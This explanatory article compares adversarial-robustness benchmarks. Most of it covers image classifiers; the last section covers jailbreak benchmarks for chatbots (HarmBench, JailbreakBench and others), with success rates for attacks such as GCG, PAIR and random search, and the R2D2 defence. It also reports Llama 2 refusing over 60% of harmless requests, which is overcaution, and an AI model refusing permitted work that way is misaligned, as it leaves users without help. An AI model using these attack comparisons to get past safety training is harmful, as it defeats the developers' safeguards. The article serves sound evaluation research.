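
"Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification" tests 15 attacks on 16 models, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet, with one naturally trained network in each group. Two of the CIFAR-10 models were trained with standard PGD training and TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness. Under white-box attack, the TRADES model was more accurate than the PGD model at a perturbation budget of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15.

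A defence called ADP, which trains several networks to make different errors, kept 56.0% accuracy under one-step FGSM at 8/255, the same as PGD training. Under a multi-step attack, ADP kept 12.2%, while PGD training kept 48.3%.

*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), a later benchmark from the same group, also uses robustness curves. But a curve's reliability depends on the attack used to produce it. TRADES kept 56.8% accuracy under Dong and colleagues' multi-step attack at 8/255, compared with 53.08% under AutoAttack. The crossing at 0.15 also needs some caution, because some images already stop matching their labels at 8/255, and 0.15 is almost five times that budget.

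### Attack ensembles and the defence frontier

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, July 2026) derives a ranking from robustness curves. It uses minimum-norm attacks, so a single run gives accuracy at every perturbation budget.

Scionis and colleagues built separate sets of attacks for the ℓ0 norm, which counts changed values, and for the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. They used 17 defended models to build the sets and checked the sets on 13 others. A greedy procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the attack, or the extra steps for an existing one, that most improves AttackBench's optimality score per additional query. It stops at a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image, counting both predictions and gradient computations.

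The largest of the new sets matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 of the other models at AutoAttack's usual ℓ2 budgets. Over the whole ℓ∞ curve, it did so on ten of the 13. At the usual ℓ∞ budgets, it did so on only five, and AutoAttack was ahead by an average of 0.2 points. AutoAttack is therefore still the slightly stronger test for RobustBench's main leaderboard.

To rank the models, Scionis and colleagues first construct a defence frontier, an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best real model in the set. If d(x; f) is the smallest distance that the attacks find for image x and model f, the frontier's distance is

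d*(x) = max d(x; f), over all models f in the set

The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) compares the area under a model's robustness curve with the area under the frontier's curve:

DOI(f) = Area(f) / Area(frontier)

As in AttackBench, the area equals the average distance, and images that the model gets wrong without any attack have a distance of zero. Suppose model A has distances of 2, 4 and 6 on three images, for an average of 4, and model B has 5, 3 and 1, for an average of 3. The frontier uses the larger distance for each image, which gives 5, 4 and 6, for an average of 5. Dividing each model's average by the frontier's gives a DOI of 0.80 for A and 0.60 for B.

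Adding model C, with distances of 11, 1 and 0, changes the frontier to 11, 4 and 6, with an average of 7. The scores of A and B fall to 0.57 and 0.43, although neither model has changed. Their order stays the same because every model's area is divided by the same number. Scores from different sets of models are not comparable, which is why Scionis and colleagues publish a fixed reference set.

Model C scores 0.57, the same as A. At a budget of 1.5, A is right on all three images and C on only one, but C's very large distance on the first image makes up for this. The DOI doesn't require choosing a single budget, but it weights every budget equally up to the largest distance in the set, including budgets that may not matter in practice.

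Real models show the same effect. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm, a network by Gowal and others has the highest DOI at 87.7%, followed by Cui's at 83.8% and Wang's at 83.7%. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, Gowal's network keeps 66.5% accuracy and the other two keep 67.8%. RobustBench's method would rank Gowal's network last of the three, so its lead on the DOI must come from other budgets.

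Scionis and colleagues also recomputed AutoAttack's ranking at ten budgets. Under the ℓ2 norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by five places or more. Under the ℓ∞ norm, all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two places.

These figures probably exaggerate how much the choice between two reasonable budgets matters. At a budget close to zero, the ranking mostly reflects clean accuracy. At a very large budget, nearly every model fails, and a few of the 1,000 test images can move a model several places in the ranking. Still, a model's rank clearly depends on the budget.

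A model's rank also depends on the norm. Gowal's network, trained for the ℓ∞ norm, ranks first under that norm but sixteenth under ℓ2. At AutoAttack's usual budgets, it keeps 66.5% accuracy under ℓ∞, 64.2% under ℓ2 and 9.1% under ℓ1. RobustBench has no leaderboard for ℓ1 attacks, so its users would not see this weakness there.

Additional queries can only lower a model's curve, so the method can reject some new defences early. If a candidate's curve after 4,000 queries is below an established model's curve after 12,000, the candidate will score lower on the benchmark. It may still be the more robust model, because a stronger attack might lower the established model's curve further.

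All the attacks in the new sets use gradients, so the rankings are unreliable for defences that mask gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding gradient-free attacks. AutoAttack already includes one, Square Attack, as a check.

All 30 models in the comparison are defended. Adding a naturally trained network would hardly change the frontier, because such a network is rarely the most robust model on an image, and its score would probably be close to zero. The network by Stutz, which has 0.0% accuracy at 8/255, has a DOI of 1.3% under the ℓ∞ norm. Without a naturally trained network, the index compares defences only with one another and cannot show how much robustness each gained over natural training or how much clean accuracy it lost.

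## Scoring a model relative to reference models

A defence with 84% clean accuracy could be two points or ten below what natural training would have achieved. A defence with 40% accuracy under an attack is also hard to judge without knowing what other defences achieve against it. Benchmarks can address both problems by including reference models. Comparing a defence with naturally trained models shows how much clean accuracy it loses for its robustness, while comparing it with models adversarially trained against the same attack shows how its robustness compares with what is attainable.

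### The accuracy gap

RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard includes only one naturally trained network, which is a thin basis for judging the cost of 98 defences. *VanillaBench*, a July 2026 study by Niklas Bunzel, adds many more natural references. For each of 186 models from four RobustBench leaderboards, it computes

gap = clean accuracy of the robust model − clean accuracy of the natural reference

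A negative gap means that the robust model is less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel used several kinds of reference:

- Papers with Code, a website that collects published results, supplied the best and the median natural accuracy for each dataset, and the median of the top ten.
- The same-year reference is the best natural accuracy published by the year in which the robust model appeared.
- The matched-architecture reference is the accuracy of the same network design after natural training, taken from public model collections and original papers.

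The mean gaps, in percentage points, were:

| Leaderboard | Robust models | Best natural | Median natural | Best of the same year | Matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | −12.0 | −11.4 | −11.9 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −7.7 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | −29.5 | −24.3 | −29.4 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | −17.9 | −9.5 | −17.8 | −8.5 |

Matching the architecture removes more than a third of the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ gap and about half of the ImageNet gap. That part of each gap comes from comparing different networks, so it is weak evidence about adversarial training. Matching the year leaves both gaps almost unchanged, because the best natural CIFAR results date from 2019 and 2020 and the best ImageNet result from 2022.

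The gaps also vary widely around their means. On the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard, the gap to the best natural model ranges from 4.3 points for a combination of a robust and a natural network to 54.8 points for the small network whose robustness is mathematically proven.

### One model against two references

The top model on the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 leaderboard is a WideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse. It has 95.51% clean accuracy and 87.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its gaps to the best natural model and to its architecture match are:

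95.51 − 99.50 = −3.99

95.51 − 95.34 = +0.17

The robust network makes about nine times as many errors on clean images as the best natural model, but no more than the natural model with the same architecture.

The positive gap is doubtful because the natural and robust models are only approximately matched. Bunzel found no published natural accuracy for a WideResNet-70-16, so he substituted a WideResNet-40-8, which has 40 layers instead of 70 and is half as wide. A WideResNet-28-10, also much smaller than the robust model, has a natural accuracy of 96.0% in the same study. Using that figure would turn the gain of 0.17 points into a loss of 0.49.

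Even an exact match in architecture would leave some uncertainty. RobustBench's own naturally trained WideResNet-28-10 has 94.78% clean accuracy, 1.2 points less than the figure Bunzel used for the same architecture, so the difference must come from training. For a model this close to its reference, the choice of natural training recipe determines whether the gap is positive or negative.

### Limits of the gap figures

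Only 90 of the 186 robust models have a direct architecture match; 94 have a substitute, and two have no match. With direct matches alone, the mean gap on CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ is 7.9 points, close to the original 7.6. All 30 ImageNet matches are direct, so the 8.5-point mean gap there doesn't depend on substitutes.

The mean gap of 17.5 points for CIFAR-100 is less reliable. The top robust model on that leaderboard has 75.13% clean accuracy and a reported gap of −20.21 points, which implies a natural reference accuracy of 95.34%. This is exactly the WideResNet-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset, so the reference value looks like an error. The direct matches give a mean gap of 14.0 points, which is the safer figure even though they cover only ten models.

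Extra training data inflates the gap to the best natural model. CoCa, which has the best ImageNet accuracy at 91.0%, was pretrained on very large collections of images and text, while 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models are listed as using no additional data. Bunzel also computed references that were meant to exclude extra data, but the best accuracy stayed the same on every leaderboard, so filtering by the website's labels probably did not exclude CoCa.

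The medians depend on which results the website includes. Its ImageNet list has 105 natural entries, while the CIFAR lists have 20 to 22 entries each. The ImageNet list goes down to 38.1% because it includes models that learned from only one or a few examples per class.

Some figure captions in *VanillaBench* also contradict its tables. One caption puts the clean accuracy of every robust CIFAR-10 model at 64% or less, but the tables give a mean of 87.49%. Another gives an ImageNet reference of 93.58%, which is higher than the best natural accuracy in the tables. The tables are the better source because they agree with RobustBench's clean accuracies.

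Finally, the gap measures only accuracy on ordinary test images. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* found that adversarial training also lowered accuracy on most of its datasets of shifted images, such as photographs from unusual viewpoints. The full loss of accuracy may therefore be larger than the gap.

### Dividing by what adversarial training achieves

An adversarially trained reference helps with a different problem: some attacks are much harder to resist than others. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested whether a defence also works against attacks that its developers did not train against. They used six such attacks on models for ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. One is an ℓ1 attack, and the others warp the image, alter its JPEG-compressed form, or add fog, snow or striped patterns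 called Gabor noise. All six use the target's gradients, for example to choose the brightness of each snowflake.

Their score, Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR), adds up a model's accuracy under attack A at six strengths and divides by the accuracy that adversarial training against A can achieve:

UAR(A) = 100 · Σ Acc(A, εₖ) / Σ ATA(A, εₖ), for k = 1, …, 6

To estimate adversarial training accuracy (ATA), Kang and colleagues trained several ResNet-50 networks against attack A, each at a different strength, and took the best accuracy at each test strength. The final score is the mean UAR over the six attacks.

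The strengths need calibration because their units differ. A strength of 8 means one thing for an ℓ∞ perturbation and another for a warp. The procedure is:

1. Find the weakest useful setting, the largest strength at which an adversarially trained network still performs about as well as a natural network does on clean images (within 3 points of 87%).
2. Find the strongest useful setting, the smallest strength that either pushes an adversarially trained network below 25% accuracy or produces images that confuse people.
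3. Double the strength repeatedly from the weakest setting to the strongest, and measure the ATA each time.
4. Keep the six strengths whose ATA values are closest to those of the ℓ∞ attack at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 on the 0–255 scale.

The table shows the six Gabor strengths with their published ATA values and the accuracy of an invented model:

| Gabor strength | 6.25 | 12.5 | 25 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | Sum |
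|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATA | 84.0 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 66.2 | 44.7 | 14.6 | 369.1 |
| Invented model | 78 | 66 | 52 | 14 | 5 | 1 | 216 |

The model's UAR is 100 · 216/369.1 = 58.5. If it had the same six accuracies under fog, its UAR would be 48.0, because adversarial training works better against fog, which raises the sum of the ATA values to 449.6.

Adding the accuracies before dividing keeps the score stable. At the highest JPEG strength, the ATA is only 1.1%, so a model with 3.3% accuracy would have a ratio of 3. Averaging the six separate ratios would give this difference of 2.2 percentage points far too much weight.

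A score of 100 is not a maximum, and even models trained against the test attack usually miss it. The ATA can come from a different network at each strength, so a single network would have to match the best of them everywhere. The results for some of the ResNet-50 networks were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | UAR, ℓ∞ attack | Mean UAR, six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
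| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Raising the ℓ∞ training budget from 4/255 to 16/255 improved the ℓ∞ score by 17 points but lowered the unforeseen score by almost five. A benchmark with only ℓ∞ attacks would have shown only the improvement. Compared with the naturally trained network, the ℓ2-trained network scored 36.7 points higher on the unforeseen attacks and 9.9 points lower on clean accuracy.

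The accuracies used to compute these scores are not comparable with accuracies under AutoAttack. Kang and colleagues aimed each attack at one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing an error of any kind, so the model's accuracy stays higher.

### When the references become outdated

Kang and colleagues published their ATA values and recommended using them for every model, whatever its architecture, so that developers can score a new defence without adversarially training reference networks. However, a fixed ATA describes what a ResNet-50 could achieve in 2019. As training methods and architectures improve, more models will approach or pass 100, and the score will no longer show how much robustness is attainable.

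The reference models were modest even for 2019. They were trained on only the 100 classes of ImageNet-100, where their naturally trained counterpart has 86.7% clean accuracy. A natural ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet reached 94.2% on the same classes. A robust model trained on all of ImageNet could therefore beat the ATA at the weakest attack strengths simply by being a better classifier.

Updating the ATA values would restore their meaning but change every earlier score. If better training raised the Gabor total from 369.1 to 420, the invented model's score would drop from 58.5 to 51.4 even though the model itself had not changed.

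An update can also change how the models rank. Suppose a benchmark has two attacks, each with an ATA total of 400. Model A's accuracies add up to 300 under the first attack and 100 under the second, while model B's add up to 180 and 200. A leads with a mean score of 50, against 47.5 for B. If an update raises the first attack's ATA total to 500, A's mean falls to 42.5 and B's to 43, so B takes the lead.

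An old reference model does less harm when nobody interprets its performance as a limit. ImageNet-C, a benchmark of corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, divides a model's error on each corruption by the error on the same corruption of AlexNet, a naturally trained network from 2012. AlexNet has long been obsolete, but the benchmark uses it only to keep the hardest corruptions from dominating the average.

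In 2023, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues released a heavily revised version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* that drops the division. The new score, Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy (UA2), is the plain average of a model's accuracy under eight attacks:

UA2 = (1/8) · Σ Acc(A, ε_A), over the eight attacks

The revised benchmark covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes. It keeps the warping, JPEG, snow and Gabor attacks and adds four that overlay wood-grain rings, overlay coloured polygons, imitate a display glitch, and pixelate parts of the image. Each attack has three strengths. The main score uses the middle one, and a human study checked that images attacked at that strength still showed the same thing.

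UA2 cannot become outdated in the way UAR can, but it does not measure how close a model is to the best attainable score. An ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 scores 13.9%, compared with 1.6% for a naturally trained one, but 13.9% could be close to the limit for that architecture or far below it.

With a plain average, one attack can also determine which model ranks higher. DINOv2, a large transformer pretrained without labels or adversarial training, averages 27.7%, and an adversarially trained ViT-Base averages 25.8%. Under the polygon attack, DINOv2 keeps 46.2% accuracy and ViT-Base keeps 8.1%. Without that attack, ViT-Base would lead 28.3% to 25.1%. An ATA value for the polygon attack would show whether 46.2% is exceptional or easy to achieve.

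### What each reference controls for

| Reference | What it holds constant | What can still distort the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Best natural model | Dataset | Architecture, model size and extra training data |
| Median natural model | Dataset | The selection of published results |
| Best natural model of the same year | Dataset and date | Architecture, model size and extra training data |
| Natural model with the same architecture | Dataset and network design | Training recipe, extra data and approximate matches |
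| Models adversarially trained against the test attack | Dataset, attack and strength | Architecture and age of the reference models |

The right reference model depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company that chooses a robust model over the most accurate natural model available loses the full difference in accuracy, whatever causes it. A researcher who wants to know how adversarial training changed a network needs a reference with the same architecture, data and training recipe, apart from the adversarial training itself. *VanillaBench* matches only the architecture.

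### Is the accuracy gap necessary?

The gaps describe existing models, and researchers disagree about whether better methods could close them. Tsipras and colleagues argue that the conflict between clean accuracy and robustness can be inherent, and they proved that it is for an artificial data distribution. On real images, they found that adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when there are few training images but lowers it as more are added. If the loss came simply from a shortage of data, adding images should have reduced it.

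*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a similar result for another family of artificial tasks. Even with unlimited data, adversarial training reduces clean accuracy by a fixed amount in all but the simplest case.

These proofs apply to real images only if real images resemble the artificial data. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that they do not. In the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, the attacker can make the weak features of one class look like those of the other. Yang and colleagues measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes are 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, almost seven times the usual budget of 0.031. They found similar results in the other datasets after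 removing a few duplicate or very noisy images.

With classes this far apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier can exist. An attacker can move a CIFAR-10 image by at most 0.031, so the altered image is still at least 0.181 from every training image of another class. Yang and colleagues define a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class. They prove that if all classes are at least 2r apart, no perturbation of size r or less can change a correct answer.

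However, this classifier needs to know every possible image of each class. A real learner has only a finite training set, and a new photograph of a cat may be far from every cat photograph in it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that there is a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and ordinary training easily finds a perfectly accurate one, but learning a robust one takes more data.

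In a human study, Bartoldson and colleagues found that some attacked images no longer fitted their labels. A classifier that always kept the original label would therefore sometimes disagree with people. This limits how much robustness is worth having at this budget, but it doesn't show that robustness must reduce clean accuracy. The result is compatible with the distances that Yang and colleagues measured, because an altered image can stop looking like a horse without coming close to any other image in the dataset.

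Yang and colleagues blame current training methods for the gap. The robust networks they tested did much better on their training images than on new ones. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this difference for two methods and improved accuracy both on clean images and under attack.

Later experiments also show that part of the drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training can be avoided with almost no loss of robustness. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) compares two versions of one training method on the same small CIFAR-10 network. Using a stronger attack late in training lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points, from 82.09% to 77.57%, while accuracy under AutoAttack barely changed, from 50.72% to 50.91%.

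Kaufmann and colleagues improved both clean accuracy and UA2 by combining adversarial training with PixMix, which mixes other pictures into the training images. On CIFAR-10, with a training budget of 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.1% and UA2 from 41.4% to 47.4%. However, *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to several kinds of attack, cites work in which stronger regularisation improved robustness to unforeseen attacks but lowered clean accuracy.

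The conflict between clean and robust accuracy may be avoidable for some images but not others. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses a simple model in which hard examples are those whose useful signal is smaller than the perturbation budget. In this model, training on more hard examples raises clean accuracy on hard test examples but lowers robust accuracy on them, because an attacker can reverse the signal the classifier has learned to use. The size of the trade-off then depends on how many hard examples the data contain.

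The clean accuracy of an adversarially trained model also depends on the perturbation budget. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) describes proofs that, as the budget shrinks to zero, adversarially trained classifiers approach a classifier with the best possible clean accuracy. These proofs don't establish what happens at a fixed budget such as 8/255.

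There is strong evidence that current methods lose more accuracy than they need to, but no experiment has shown that a method can close the whole gap on a dataset such as ImageNet. The 8.5-point gap to matched architectures on ImageNet is an average over existing defences, so it doesn't measure how much of the loss a better method could avoid.

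## Target models in language-model attack benchmarks

Benchmarks for chatbots have no exact counterpart to the naturally trained classifier. They test whether an attacker can get a harmful answer, such as working malware, from a language model that would normally refuse. Researchers call a successful prompt a jailbreak. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that end in a harmful answer.

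Developers usually build a chatbot by training a base model to continue ordinary text, then teaching it to follow instructions, and then teaching it to refuse harmful requests, a step known as safety training. The base model is closest to a naturally trained classifier because nobody has trained it to resist misuse. But an attack on it has no refusals to overcome, and the model does not reliably follow instructions. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) therefore supports only models that follow instructions.

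The usual target falls between the two kinds of image classifier. Its developers have trained it to refuse harmful requests, and sometimes to resist prompts written by human testers, but not to resist prompts that an algorithm has optimised against its weights. The amount of safety training also varies greatly. The table shows success rates on HarmBench's 200 standard requests, first unaltered and then under GCG, an automated white-box attack:

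| Target | Safety training | Unaltered requests | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | None, trained to be helpful | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | No specific measures | 46.0% | 88.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | Indirect, through other chatbots' conversations | 21.5% | 90.0% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Several rounds against human testers | 0.0% | 34.5% |

GCG has almost the same success rate on the first three targets, but compared with unaltered requests, it raises the rate by only 7.5 points on Zephyr, versus 68.5 on Vicuna. Zephyr fails on 83% of unaltered requests, which is comparable to an image classifier misclassifying 83% of unaltered images. Without the column for unaltered requests, readers would attribute most of Zephyr's failures to the attack.

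### How HarmBench and JailbreakBench choose targets

HarmBench tests 24 open models, whose weights anyone can download, and nine closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. Mazeika and colleagues focused on defences inside the model because filters around a model need attacks designed for each filter. However, the services for Claude and Gemini included filters they could not switch off, so those results apply to the model and its filters together.

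Robustness did not depend on model size within a family, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, but it differed much more between families. A benchmark with three sizes of Llama 2 therefore covers less of the range of robustness than one with three different families.

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, chose only four targets, two open and two closed. They call these models "undefended", although most have had safety training, because no extra defence surrounds them. The success rates on 100 harmful requests were:

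| Attack | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, prompts by another language model | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| GCG | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| A popular human-written prompt | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random search from a hand-tuned prompt | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

Llama 2 would look almost immune in a benchmark with only the first three attacks.

The benchmark also tests each model with added defences, reusing prompts that the attacks had found for the undefended model. A filter for unnatural text lowered GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 80% to 3% and left PAIR's at 69%. Chao and colleagues note that such figures are only lower bounds on what an adaptive attack could achieve.

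A chatbot that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score, so JailbreakBench includes 100 harmless requests on the same topics as its harmful ones. Measuring how often a model answers them serves the same purpose as measuring clean accuracy. Llama 2 refused more than 60% of them and Vicuna refused 9%, so some of Llama 2's apparent robustness comes from refusing too much.

### R2D2, a model trained against one attack

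Mazeika and colleagues also built a target that is adversarially trained in nearly the sense used for images. Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2) alternates between attacking the current model and training it on the result, as PGD training does. The attack is GCG, which takes about 20 minutes to produce one prompt for a model of this size. To save time, the procedure keeps a pool of 180 prompts and improves them gradually:

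1. Pick eight prompts from the pool and run five steps of GCG on them against the current weights.
2. Update the weights to make the model refuse these prompts.
3. Repeat for 500 updates, replacing 20% of the pool after every 50.

The training loss has three parts. If p(harmful) is the probability that the model gives to the text the attacker wants, and p(refusal) is the probability of a fixed refusal, then

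loss = −log(1 − p(harmful)) − log p(refusal) + ordinary conversation loss

The first term is 2.30 when p(harmful) is 0.9 and 0.11 when it is 0.1. The last term preserves the model's general ability. Adversarial training for images aims to keep the model's answer the same when the input changes slightly, whereas this training restricts what the model will output at all.

R2D2 starts from the Mistral 7B base model and uses Zephyr's training code, so Zephyr is a natural reference for it. On all 400 text requests, the success rates were:

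| Method | Zephyr 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 32.5% | 5.5% |
| AutoPrompt, a search similar to GCG | 60.5% | 15.3% | 5.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 66.0% | 0.8% | 13.6% |
| Stochastic few-shot, prompts by another model | 62.0% | 4.3% | 43.5% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 9.3% | 48.0% |
| TAP, a relative of PAIR | 66.5% | 9.3% | 60.8% |
| Unaltered requests | 65.8% | 0.8% | 14.2% |

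R2D2 is by far the most robust of the three models against GCG and a related attack, but it is barely more robust than Zephyr against TAP. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement is smaller for attacks unlike the one used in training, and suggest training against several different attacks.

The ranking of R2D2 and Llama 2 depends on the mix of attacks. Seven of HarmBench's 16 text methods, including GCG, search over tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads. The average attack success rate against R2D2 is 2.7% for these seven and 31.4% for the other nine, which include the unaltered requests. Against Llama 2, the averages are 13.8% and 4.2%. Over all 16 methods, Llama 2 looks safer, with 8.4% against R2D2's 18.9%. But if 12 of the 16 had been token searches and each group's averages had stayed the same, R2D2 would have looked safer, with 9.9% against 11.4%. R2D2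 looks safer once token searches make up more than about 71% of the methods.

An average failure rate can also be far below the worst case. Llama 2's average is 8.4%, but random search achieved 90% on it in JailbreakBench. R2D2's 5.5% under GCG measures resistance to only one search method, since its worst-case failure rate is at least the 60.8% found with TAP. Image networks trained on single-step attacks also fail against stronger attacks, although in their case the stronger attack stays within the same perturbation budget.

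R2D2's safety training also fell short when no attack was used. The model gave harmful answers to 1% of the standard requests but to 48% of those that came with a passage of background text. For Llama 2, the figures were 0% and 3%.

### Deciding whether an answer is harmful

Image benchmarks compare the predicted class with the label, while chatbot benchmarks need a judge, usually another language model, to decide whether each answer counts as a success.

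HarmBench counts an attack as successful if the answer is a clear attempt to do what was requested, even if, for example, the resulting code has errors. A target that complies but does the task badly is therefore not scored as safe. Mazeika and colleagues trained a Llama 2 13B model as the judge, and it agreed with human labels on 93.2% of answers. For copyrighted text, a separate program checks whether the answer contains the original. Developers may not tune attacks or defences on the test requests or the test judge.

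JailbreakBench selected its judge by comparing six candidates on 300 prompts and answers that three experts had labelled. Llama 3 70B agreed with the experts' majority on 90.7%, and GPT-4 on 90.3%. Chao and colleagues chose Llama 3 because its weights are public and will not change. HarmBench's judge agreed on only 78.3%, partly because it wrongly flagged many harmless examples. A simple rule that counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack agreed on 56.0%.

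Even a good judge can distort the results for a robust target. On JailbreakBench's labelled set, Llama 3 wrongly flagged 11.6% of the harmless answers and missed 5.5% of the harmful ones. With the same error rates, a target with a true success rate of 5% would have a measured rate of

0.05 × 0.945 + 0.95 × 0.116 = 15.7%

while a true rate of 50% would become 53.1%. In practice, the errors depend on what the target writes. The judge recorded 0% for two attacks on Llama 2, so it evidently makes few mistakes on plain refusals. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) makes the same point about judges in general, and its own comparison of four judges used attacks on both defended and undefended targets.

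The choice of judge can reverse a ranking of attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, with 50 requests for each model. The average success rates of three of the attacks were:

| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Qwen3 30B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
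| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The translation attack ranked first of the eight under the first two methods and last under the third. Without human labels, these figures cannot show which judge is most accurate. But Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's answers to the translation attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, with no refusal and no harmful content.

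The choice of judge can also change which target appears safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, respectively.

Some disagreement between benchmarks comes from how they define success. *JailMeter* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the model gives a complete answer that serves the malicious purpose. On *JailMeter*'s labelled set, HarmBench's judging method classified 79.7% of answers correctly, but only 52.7% of those it counted as successes met the stricter standard.

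### Which targets recent benchmarks include

*SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses five open and five closed targets, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tests five added defences. It lists how each developer made its model safe, but the entries for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3 235B are "not disclosed". Outsiders therefore cannot classify these two models by how they were trained, as an image benchmark would. Nguyen and colleagues include two models from 2023 among their targets. Including them helps comparison with older papers but reveals little about current chatbots.

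Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, selected target models by a rule rather than by personal choice. They ranked open chat models by downloads over the previous month, in two size classes, and allowed one model per developer in each class. They excluded closed models because sending prompts to a company's servers could expose the secret test set, and because terms of service may forbid attacks. This produced eight targets, none with an added defence. Selecting by popularity makes the targets relevant to users but does not ensure that they vary in safety training.

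Each target serves as its own baseline. The benchmark poses 264 harmful requests directly and then in attacked form, and reports

resilience gap = safe answers without attack − safe answers under attack

with both terms as percentages. Across all targets, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. The three models with at most 31 billion parameters had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies an average close to zero for the five larger ones. Three of those gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it.

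A negative gap may have causes other than robustness. Maple and colleagues suggest that a model may fail to understand the altered request, or may have learned to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request is harmless. The judge may also be wrong, since language-model judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe.

The selection of requests also affects the baseline. Maple and colleagues kept only requests that at least two of 12 trial models had answered unsafely, and preferred those that most of the other models had handled safely, so the 11.08% does not estimate how often these models fail on harmful requests in general. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* describes another benchmark, GuidedBench, which uses only requests that modern models refuse, much as some image benchmarks count only images that the target had classified correctly.

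Maple and colleagues used Qwen2.5 7B to choose attack settings and to generate one attack's prompts, and later found that it was also one of the eight target models. They kept it as a target but warned that its gap may be too large.

### From open models to closed ones

Researchers often use transfer attacks, which they craft on an open model (the surrogate) and then apply to closed models. In JailbreakBench, prompts that GCG found on Vicuna succeeded for 80% of requests on Vicuna, 47% on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4. Xu and colleagues define a transfer ratio as the success rate on the new target divided by the rate on the original. These results give ratios of 0.59 for GPT-3.5 and 0.05 for GPT-4, so a result on Vicuna is weak evidence about closed models as a group.

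HarmBench includes a version of GCG that searches on two Llama 2 and two Vicuna models at once. Comparing its results with those for unaltered requests shows how much the attack added:

| Target | Unaltered requests | Transfer attack | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, one of the surrogates | 24.3% | 60.8% | +36.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | 65.8% | 61.1% | −4.7 |
| R2D2 | 14.2% | 0.0% | −14.2 |
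| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 21.3% | 38.9% | +17.6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 21.0% | 22.0% | +1.0 |
| Claude 2 | 2.0% | 2.7% | +0.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 18.0% | 18.0% | 0.0 |

GPT-4 gave harmful answers almost as often without the attack as with it, so the 22.0% on GPT-4 is weak evidence of transfer. The small difference does not prove that the attack had no effect, because it may have helped with some requests and hindered others. On R2D2, the attack clearly reduced harmful answers, perhaps because the model had learned to refuse anything that resembles GCG's prompts.

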